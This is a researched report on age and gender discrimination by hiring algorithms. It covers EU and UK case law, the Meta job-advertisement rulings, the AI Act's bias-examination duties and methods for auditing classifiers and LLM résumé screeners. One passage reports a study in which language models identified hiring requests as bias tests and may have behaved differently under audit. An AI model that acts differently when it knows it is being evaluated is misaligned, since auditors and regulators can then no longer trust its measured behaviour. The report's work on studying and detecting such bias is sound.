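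Graduation year is a looser proxy for age, since some people graduate at 45, so a screen that relies on it is more likely to discriminate indirectly. Direct and indirect discrimination are harder to tell apart when a network combines hundreds of features. Most lawyers treat biased algorithms as a matter of indirect discrimination, but Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some of them discriminate directly. The distinction matters because an employer can defend indirect discrimination on ordinary business grounds but can rarely defend direct discrimination at all. Ignorance is not a defence to either kind. The Dutch article *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) points out that an organisation is responsible even if it did not realise that its AI system was discriminating indirectly.

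### How applicants prove a disadvantage

European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a British rule that protected only employees with two years' service against unfair dismissal. In the year at issue, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89, which would have passed the American test. The Court thought this gap looked too small on its own to show a disadvantage, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. The British judges then found from several years of figures that the rule did put women at a disadvantage, although they accepted the government's justification for it.

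The employer's ratio of 0.76 is therefore not conclusive by itself. A tribunal would probably still expect the employer to justify its screen, because a 12-point gap among 2,000 applicants is unlikely to be due to chance.

Claimants don't always need statistics to show that a rule puts a group at a disadvantage. West Yorkshire Police required a law degree for the top pay grade in one of its legal teams. Terence Homer, who was in his early sixties, would have reached the retirement age of 65 before he could finish a part-time degree. The UK Supreme Court held in 2012 that the requirement put people of his age at a disadvantage, and sent the case back to the tribunal to reconsider whether the police could justify it.

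Applicants also don't need to know what causes a disparity. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, made staff pass a skills test before promotion. Candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger candidates, and ethnic minority candidates at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody could explain these gaps. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that the candidates didn't have to explain the gap, only to show that it existed and that the test had disadvantaged them. On this reasoning, a rejected applicant doesn't have to work out which features inside a network lower older people's scores.

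Getting the figures can be harder. The Court of Justice decided in *Danfoss* in 1989 that when an employer's pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that it is not discriminating. But a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's records. Galina Meister, a software engineer whom a German company turned down twice, asked whom it had hired instead and why. The Court held in 2012 that the company did not have to tell her, although a judge could count its refusal against it. European employers therefore have less reason than Workday had to keep their bias tests secret, but applicants still have no right to see them.

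### The proportionality test

Once applicants have shown a disadvantage, the employer must prove that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Choosing people who will do the job well is a legitimate aim. The screen must also be appropriate, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. The two sides would argue over the managers' ratings on this point, as they would in an American court.

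The screen must then be necessary, which it is not if the employer could have achieved the aim with less harm to older applicants. British courts also weigh the benefit to the employer against the harm to the group. Suppose that a differently trained network would pass 46% of older applicants instead of 38%, with 79% accuracy for them instead of 80%. A British tribunal could decide that one percentage point of accuracy doesn't justify rejecting 80 more older people. In an American age case, the employer could still win despite the existence of the other network.

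### Why the law treats sex and age differently

Employers may choose staff by sex only under narrow exceptions, and accurate prediction is not one of them. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* gives the example of a women's clothing brand, which may recruit only women as models for its advertising.

Insurers once had an exception of that kind. A 2004 directive required them to charge women and men the same, but let member states exempt insurers with reliable statistics showing that sex affected the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive treated women and men as being in comparable situations, and that an exemption with no end date defeated the directive's purpose. It did not question the statistics.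 The outcome resembles that of the 1978 American ruling on the Los Angeles pension fund.

The European Commission then advised insurers that they could still use a feature that correlates with sex if it was a true risk factor in its own right. Its example was engine size in car insurance, which insurers could use even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. This standard is close to Prince and Schwarcz's test for a proxy.

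The rules on age are looser. Article 6 of Directive 2000/78, which covers employment and training, lets member states allow different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim, such as employment policy, and is appropriate and necessary. For instance, an employer may be able to set a maximum recruitment age so that new staff work for a reasonable period before they retire. Under Britain's Equality Act, age is the only attribute for which an employer can justify direct discrimination in this way.

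An employer may not add age to a network just because it improves the predictions. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a law firm had made a partner retire at 65. The UK Supreme Court held that direct age discrimination can be justified only if it serves a public-interest aim, such as sharing opportunities between generations, and that cutting costs or becoming more competitive is not enough. The firm's wish to give younger lawyers a prospect of partnership qualified, and a tribunal later accepted 65 as a proportionate age. Wanting a more accurate screen is not a comparable aim, though an employer may rely on it to defend a neutral feature such as recent experience, because the public-interest requirement applies only to direct discrimination.

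The Court of Justice has accepted age limits for some physically demanding jobs. In 2010 it allowed a German fire service to refuse applicants over 30, after the government produced evidence that few people over 45 could still fight fires. Four years later it rejected the same limit for local police in Oviedo, Spain, because their duties were less strenuous and a fitness test could identify candidates who were not strong enough. The second ruling is the better guide for office work, where an employer can usually test the ability the job requires.

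European law protects people of every age, whereas the ADEA protects only those aged 40 and over. An employer that lowered its threshold for older applicants would therefore have to justify this to younger ones. Lowering it for women would be harder still. The Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, but only if the man's individual circumstances can still change the decision. Britain has a similar rule for breaking ties. Cheshire Police tried to extend it by treating all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then preferring those from under-represented groups. An employment tribunal ruled in 2019 that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not equally qualified. An employer that treated everyone with a score above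 0.5 as tied would run the same risk.

British law lets lenders consider age if they assess risk using relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. The American rule for credit is similar but adds special protection for people aged 62 or over.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Two equality bodies applied these rules to an algorithm in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had paid Facebook to show real job advertisements with neutral wording and pictures, and Facebook's algorithm decided who saw them. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that advertisements for mechanics went to men 96% of the time and those for receptionists went to women 97% of the time. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*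 reports that, across several countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for typically female ones.

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Showing job advertisements counts as a service under Dutch equality law, and the experiment created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*.

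Meta doesn't let advertisers target job advertisements by gender in the Netherlands, but the disparity arose anyway because the algorithm learns from what users click on. If more men than women click on advertisements for mechanics' jobs, it can learn to show them to men, and women who would have applied may not see them. Meta acknowledged that gender can be an input to the algorithm. This might have supported a claim of direct discrimination, but the complainants had asked the Institute about indirect discrimination.

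The Institute was also asked about age. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that the experiment showed some advertisements going more to certain age groups, but that the Institute did not find age discrimination (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026).

The French Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion about sex on October 10, 2025, and gave Meta three months to report how it would make job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

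Neither decision binds Meta. The French body made recommendations, and a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings but could depart from them, as Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Even so, the Dutch decision shows that a complainant can succeed without access to the algorithm. Global Witness needed only an advertising account and the audience figures that Facebook gives its customers.

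### The AI Act's duty to look for bias

Discrimination law is usually enforced after someone complains. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that companies must meet before they sell or use certain systems. It classes credit scoring systems as high-risk, along with any system intended for recruitment, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

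Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, sets out both definitions. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both provider and deployer, while one that licenses a vendor's tool is normally only the deployer.

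Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The employer in the running example would have to examine the managers' ratings as well as the applications, which might reveal the 100 older workers who did well but were rated poorly. Providers must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs shape their future inputs. For example, if the screen passes few people over 55, the next version will have few ratings of people that age to learn from.

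The Act doesn't specify a measure of fairness or a permissible gap, so a provider has to decide whether to compare selection rates, error rates or something else. A claim of indirect discrimination starts from a disadvantage to a group, so a provider that checked only equalized odds could miss the 12-point gap that its customers might have to justify.

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for recruitment, credit and the other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

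EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and eight other organisations, argues that this gives providers a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline. The incentive exists because a vendor that launched a hiring screen in November 2027 and never changed its design would never have to carry out the examination Article 10 requires. Its customers would still be liable for discrimination, but applicants would have to discover it themselves.

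### Which audits need sensitive data

An auditor must know who belongs to each of two groups to compare how a screen treats them. The GDPR, the European data protection law, can prevent the auditor from using this information. Article 9 generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex.

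An employer that wants to audit its applicant screening by age or sex needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in checking that it treats applicants lawfully. It must still tell applicants how it uses their data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. An audit by ethnicity or disability also needs an exception to the prohibition on processing special categories of data. Explicit consent is one, but regulators doubt that consent is freely given when applicants fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

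The Digital Omnibus replaced the exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act with a broader one, Article 4a. The new article lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must meet six conditions, (a) to (f), on top of the GDPR's usual requirements.

Condition (a) applies when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot be used to detect and correct bias effectively. A vendor could test for some kinds of ethnic bias by swapping names on invented CVs, but it would need data about real applicants to find out whether the screen passes ethnic minority candidates at a lower rate in practice.

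Condition (b) requires technical limits on reusing the data, together with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. One such measure is pseudonymisation, in which the vendor replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. Condition (c) requires strict, documented access controls, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.

Condition (d) bars the provider from passing the data to other parties or giving them access to it. Read literally, this would prevent a provider from sharing the data with the kind of independent auditor that New York City requires. A contractor that handles data only on the provider's instructions might not count as another party, but the article is unclear on this.

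Condition (e) requires the provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A vendor that retrains its network a year later may therefore have to collect the data again. Condition (f) requires the provider's records to explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, can use the exception under the same conditions. The bias they are looking for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for it. The article is in a chapter of the AI Act that already applies, so companies can apparently use it now, more than a year before Article 10 makes searching for bias compulsory.

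### Objections to Article 4a

The EU's data protection authorities, the board of national regulators (EDPB) and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions (EDPS), supported the broader exception in principle. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that undetected bias can put more people at risk than the audit does. They objected to the European Commission's proposal to weaken "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and lawmakers restored the stricter wording. They also wanted the law to give examples of lower-risk systems whose biases were serious enough to justify using sensitive data.

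EDRi objects to the final version too. It argues that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also argues that pseudonymisation offers weak protection because AI tools can identify the people behind the codes. It points out that systems outside the high-risk class escape most of the AI Act's other requirements, which makes misuse harder for regulators to notice.

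Data protection regulators can investigate any company that relies on Article 4a, as the EDPB and EDPS stress. However, regulators have to know which companies to investigate, and EDRi is right that the article doesn't require companies to announce that they are using the exception. But if the exception were refused, a company that may not record ethnicity could not compare selection rates by ethnicity, and neither could the people it rejects.

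Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals, and must stop processing a person's data if that person asks in writing.

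## How to measure whether a classifier is fair

To audit its screen for age bias, the employer has to find out how old its applicants are, decide which age groups to compare and choose an outcome to compare them on. It then calculates the gap in that outcome between the groups, with a margin of error, and works out what the gap means.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Many organisations don't know the protected attributes of the people they assess. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. US law restricted lenders from collecting demographic data to stop them using it to discriminate, France does not collect racial statistics, and people may not want to give this information to an institution they distrust. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says in *Mobley v. Workday* that the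 data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

The employer could ask for dates of birth on a voluntary form that recruiters never see, but those who answer may not be typical. Suppose every younger applicant answers but only 500 older ones do, mostly people with strong recent careers, and 250 of them pass. The older group's measured selection rate is then 50%, and the 12-point gap disappears from the data.

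*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that the way labels go missing can change both the disparities an audit reports and the remedy it recommends. Recommendations can also change between runs of the same audit, so auditors need to measure that variation before attributing a change to missing labels.

### Inferring the attribute

When a dataset doesn't record the protected attribute, auditors often infer it from other data. US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, using census figures. One such estimate supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen.

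In the paper's example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group a and 30 from group b, and a poor one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

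The auditor could instead count each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in group a and 0.3 of a person in group b. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours from both groups alike. If it favoured group a within each neighbourhood, the weighted estimate would be too small. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. Assigning each person to a single group overstated the disparities, and weighting understated them. Assigning only people whose group was at least 90% certain made the overstatement worse and left out 63% of applications.

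Estimating age from graduation year can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the auditor assumes that everyone graduated at 22, and that 100 of the applicants over 40 graduated late enough to seem younger. If the screen also relies on graduation year, it may pass 50 of them. The auditor would then find that 330 of 900 apparently older applicants passed (37%), compared with 550 of 1,100 apparently younger ones (50%). The measured gap would be 13 points instead of 12.

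Random errors in inferring people's groups usually make a gap between those groups look smaller. If a program that guesses gender from first names misclassified one in ten women and one in ten men at random, a true gap of 12 points between equally large groups would appear as 9.6. Auditors who know a program's error rate can correct for it. Doing so changed the results of some statistical tests in *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets that used software to infer gender and age. But *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an auditor who has only proxies for the protected attribute generally can't determine the true disparity.

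Dong and Wang add a moral objection, arguing that any guess at a person's gender is to some degree illegitimate because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They still think that guesses can produce valid totals for comparing the treatment of women and men. The same totals can't measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, whose gender the software often gets wrong or has no category for. They would permit guessing only where it helps to fight discrimination and no other reasonable method would.

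### Bands or a continuous measure for age

An auditor can divide age into bands or treat it as a number. A cutoff of 40 suits a claim under the ADEA, although it can hide differences within the older group. Auditors should choose the bands before they see the results, because someone who tries enough cutoffs will find a gap by chance. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared people under 35 with people over 45, which makes the contrast clearer but gives no information about people aged 35 to 45.

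Treating age as a number avoids having to choose age bands. The auditor might estimate how much the chance of passing changes with each extra ten years, or calculate a correlation. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked ChatGPT to score résumés from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of 0.27 between the score and the applicant's age. Age therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). When they held occupation and name constant, each extra year of age added only about 0.04 points.

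Both measures assume a roughly straight-line relationship. A screen that passed half of all 45-year-olds but only a quarter of 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds could have zero correlation with age. Plotting the selection rate against age would show the curve.

### When nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

An employer can compare selection rates across groups using only its own decisions, but to compare true positive rates it also needs to know how rejected applicants would have performed, which it never sees.

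Suppose the employer hires all 380 older applicants who pass and later finds that 240 of them do well. It doesn't know how many of the 620 rejected older applicants would have done well. If none would have, the true positive rate for older applicants is 240/240, or 100%. If all would have, it is 240/860, or 28%. The same calculation for younger applicants gives a range from 44% to 100%. The employer therefore can't tell whether suitable older applicants or suitable younger applicants are more likely to pass.

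The employer could narrow the range of possible true positive rates by hiring some rejected applicants at random. If it hired 100 of the 620 rejected applicants and 10 did well, about 62 of the 620 would probably have done well, and the estimated true positive rate would be 79%. Allowing for chance, the rate would lie roughly between 71% and 90%. Few employers will hire 100 people they expect to fail, but a paid trial or a work test might provide similar information for less money.

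Researchers who test language models face the same problem, because many have compared a model's choices with recruiters' ratings or past hires. Castleman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that those human decisions may themselves be wrong or biased. They instead built pairs of résumés in which they knew which candidate was better. From 186 real job descriptions, they wrote résumés that met every requirement, then made a weaker or stronger version of each by removing some required qualifications or adding some preferred ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of these pairs.

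Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of candidates with equal qualifications but different signals of race and gender. The models often picked one candidate instead of declaring a tie, and for some jobs, such as software engineering, some models favoured women and Black candidates. These pairs can reveal mistakes without hiring records, but they can't show whether the qualifications in the job advertisement predict good work.

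### The margin of error

A gap between two groups of applicants is partly chance, because slightly different people might have applied. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. The results for selection rates of 50% and 38% are as follows.

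| Applicants in each group | Gap | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 points | ±4 | 8 to 16 |
| 500 | 12 points | ±6 | 6 to 18 |
| 100 | 12 points | ±14 | −2 to 26 |

With 100 people per group, the audit can't distinguish the gap from zero or rule out a gap of 25 points. A vendor that reports "no significant difference" from such an audit has therefore shown very little. An audit needs roughly 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

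Combining attributes makes the groups smaller. Suppose each age group in the running example contains 500 men and 500 women, with these selection rates:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 44% | 46% | 45% |
| Women | 56% | 30% | 43% |
| Both | 50% | 38% | |

An audit by gender alone would find a 2-point gap, which is within its margin of error. It would miss that older women pass at a much lower rate than everyone else. Among women, the older group's pass rate is 26 points lower than the younger group's, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Among men, the older group's pass rate is only slightly higher.

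Finer divisions become impractical. Five age bands, two genders and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations, with an average of 50 applicants in each. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. An auditor who makes 40 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if the screen treats everyone alike. The auditor therefore has to set a stricter standard for each comparison.

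### Gaps, swap tests and probes

A gap in outcomes shows that a classifier affects two groups differently, but not why. A swap test checks for one possible reason by changing the protected attribute in a record and seeing whether the decision changes. The tester also has to change any facts that depend on the attribute. For example, *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes "husband" to "wife" when it turns a man's record into a woman's.

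Akash and colleagues simulated a hiring program that uses only an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college. In the simulation, ethnicity influences which college people attend. When they changed each applicant's ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants. This figure depends on their assumption about how ethnicity affects college rank.

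If the employer's screen has no age field, it passes a simple swap test for every applicant but still has a 12-point gap. Conversely, a screen that raised older engineers' scores and lowered older salespeople's could fail many swap tests while advancing the same share of applicants from each age group.

A probe can find the attribute in the network's representation Z even if the network never uses that attribute. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, one that tracks skill and one that tracks age, and the network multiplies the age number by zero when it computes the score. A probe could predict age perfectly from Z, even though the age number has no effect on any decision.

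Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, found this mismatch in deepfake detectors, networks that judge whether an image of a face is genuine. Many detectors wrongly flag genuine photographs of some groups more often than those of others. The researchers trained a detector, IIL, to perform equally well for six groups defined by gender and skin tone. They measured the largest difference between any two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever was larger. For four detectors, they also trained a probe to identify a face's group from the network's internal numbers.

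| Detector | Largest error-rate gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.6 points | 55.1% |
| DAG-FDD | 12.2 points | 37.7% |
| PG-FDD | 9.6 points | 22.1% |
| IIL | 1.5 points | 41.1% |

Always guessing the most common group would be correct 17.0% of the time. PG-FDD therefore hid group membership best, but its error-rate gap was more than six times as large as IIL's. Ezeakunne and colleagues explain that IIL's training penalised unequal performance but did nothing to remove group information from the network.

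A successful probe is thus weak evidence that a decision is unfair. It is better evidence of a future risk, since an employer that reuses Z for another job might train a new final step that does rely on age. An unsuccessful probe isn't conclusive either, because the probes in this study could find only linear patterns and a more flexible one might have found more.

IIL's results for age also show why an audit should cover groups that the developers did not train for. Its error-rate gap between age groups was the smallest of the 11 detectors in the study, but the share of faces it flagged as fake differed by up to 14.3 percentage points between age groups, the third-largest difference. Its training had equalised flagging rates only across six groups defined by gender and skin tone, and the mix of ages varied widely among them. The age labels were software estimates.

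### Audits of language models that screen résumés

Researchers can run swap tests on language models without access to real applicants, so most recent audits of résumé screening use them. The most detailed results on age come from Bone and colleagues. They gave ten open models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to call for interview. Across 76 occupations, they varied one candidate's graduation date and name to signal age, gender and race. All ten models selected older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, while most tended to prefer women.

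They also counted how often at least nine of the ten models would usually reject the same candidate, the kind of widespread exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman. This happened to 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of age, gender and race, the figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

The size of the age penalty is less certain than its direction. The older candidates had the same skills and job titles as the younger ones, so a model may have scored some of them lower for slow progress since college. The models also had to be small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and employers may use larger ones.

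Two other studies seem to contradict this result, but they measured different things. In the ChatGPT study by Guilbeault and colleagues, scores rose with age, and rose more for men. But GPT-4o mini had written the résumés, and those of older applicants could also list more experience, so the study compared different résumés and was not a swap test. The model had also made women 1.6 years younger than men on average and given them almost a year less experience, so a swap test on the finished résumés would miss part of the bias. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, then asked the same about older workers. Nine leaned towards older workers. A model's answers to such questions evidently don't predict which candidate it will choose.

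Findings on gender depend on the model. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements and found that most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates on each of 13 models. GPT-3.5, from 2023, passed only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap.

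The result also depends on what the auditor changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a smaller test with identical wording, name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect. A test that changed only these details would therefore miss much of the gap. Whether the rest of the gap matters in practice depends on how differently real women and men describe themselves, which Keita and colleagues did not measure.

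In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) question whether models behave normally during such tests. They sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names, which signalled race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test for bias.

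The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But ties don't show how a model would rank applicants who differ in other ways. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed applications of different quality, which made the test harder to recognise. In this test, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race or gender they found. An auditor who always lists the older candidate second could mistake this advantage for age bias. Bone and colleagues avoided the problem by showing every pair in both orders.

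## Why networks learn age and gender from other features

If a classifier fails swap tests because it uses the gender column, its developer can usually fix that quickly. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) trained a small network on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Reversing people's recorded gender changed about 8% of the network's predictions on the test set.

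They then retrained the network under a constraint. Let x be a person's record, ρ(x) the same record with the gender reversed, and φ(x) the probabilities that the network gives to the two outcomes. The constraint requires

D(φ(x), φ(ρ(x))) ≤ c

for practically everyone, where D measures how different two sets of probabilities are and c is a small tolerance. Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce prediction errors plus a penalty for breaking the constraint. It then raises the penalty for each person whose two predictions are still too far apart and lowers it for the others. The resulting network was insensitive to the gender column for over 99% of the test set.

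Chamon and Ribeiro point out that hiding the column also works in a case this simple. But the penalties provide extra information, because a large final penalty means the constraint was hard to meet for that person. Among the 20% of people with the largest penalties, non-white people, people from outside the US and married people were more common than in the data as a whole. Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that the network had to overcome other prejudices correlated with sexism. The explanation for married people may be simpler, since another column in the original dataset lists them as "husband" or "wife", which reveals their gender.

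Neither the constraint nor hiding the gender column makes predictions independent of gender. The constraint compares each woman with an edited copy of her own record, not with the men in the data. If occupation and working hours predict both gender and pay, the network can predict lower pay for women on average and still satisfy the constraint.

### How other columns give away age

Suppose the employer in the running example deletes its applicants' dates of birth. Three of the people who apply in 2026 graduated at 22.

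| Applicant | Graduation year | Years of experience | Years out of work | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2013 | 11 | 2 | 35 |
| B | 2006 | 11 | 9 | 42 |
| C | 1997 | 27 | 2 | 51 |

The graduation year still gives away their ages, so the employer deletes that too. Years of experience can't separate A from B, and years out of work can't separate A from C. But the two columns add up to the time since graduation, and one of the network's internal numbers could be

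max(0, experience + years out of work − 17).

Among people who graduated at 22, this number is 0 for those under 40 and at least 1 for the rest. The network has thus recovered the employer's two age groups from columns that look harmless on their own.

Real CVs are less tidy, because people graduate late or leave out old jobs, but many weak clues can together reveal age. If features such as an old-fashioned job title or a discontinued program each indicate the right age group for 65% of people, independently of one another, a majority vote of five is right for 76% of people and a vote of fifteen is right for 89%. Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a CV contains far more than fifteen of them. Deleting the most obvious proxies therefore leaves much of the information about age in place, while deleting everything correlated with age would also remove experience. Which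 of these features an employer may fairly use is a moral question, and it can't be answered from the correlations.

A network's errors can also indicate which group a person belongs to. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* that features combined with the errors made on them identify groups better than features alone. If a screening model misjudges older applicants more often, a large error is a sign that the applicant is older, even though the data contain no ages.

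### Why training favours these features

A network computes something like age because doing so reduces the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. In the employer's records, 800 of the 2,000 applicants are suitable. Without any information about individuals, the best score for everyone is 0.4, which gives a total squared error of 480. With only the age group as information, the network can score younger applicants 0.5 and older ones 0.3, which reduces the total to 460. The reduction is the same whether or not age is a permissible reason, so training favours it either way.

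Knowing age doesn't improve predictions if other features already provide the same information about the label. Suppose applicants take a work test, and people with the same result are equally likely to be suitable for the job, whatever their age. An ideal learner with unlimited data would not need age. Real networks may still use it, because they tend to learn easy features first and can neglect harder ones that predict as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They call an easy feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developer wanted the network to learn.

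Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated an extreme form of simplicity bias. They joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 always appeared with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the two classes apart perfectly, but the networks they trained used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with one from the other class did not change the networks' predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

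They also built artificial data in which they could measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. By this measure, a rule that rejects everyone who graduated before 2000 needs one, while a rule that favours people with 5 to 10 or 20 to 25 years of experience needs four. The networks relied on the simple feature rather than the complex ones, even when the simple feature could classify at most 95% of cases correctly and the complex ones could classify all of them.

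In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found that a correlated attribute became a harmful shortcut only when it was easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images, then tested networks on images in which digit and colour were unrelated. A network trained to recognise the digit was right only 50% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained without the correlation. A network trained on the same kind of images to recognise the colour was right almost 100% of the time.

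Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. It quickly fell to near zero for images with the usual colour. For the exceptions, it rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the other images. In a hiring screen that learned age as a shortcut, the exceptions would be suitable older applicants and unsuitable younger ones.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified network. The shortcut is learned faster at first if

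βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀,

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and of the intended feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the employer's records, being under 40 agrees with being suitable for 500 younger and 700 older applicants, which is 60% of the total. The factor 2α − 1 is then 0.2, so age would have to be more than five times as strong as the intended feature. With 95% agreement, being slightly stronger would be enough.

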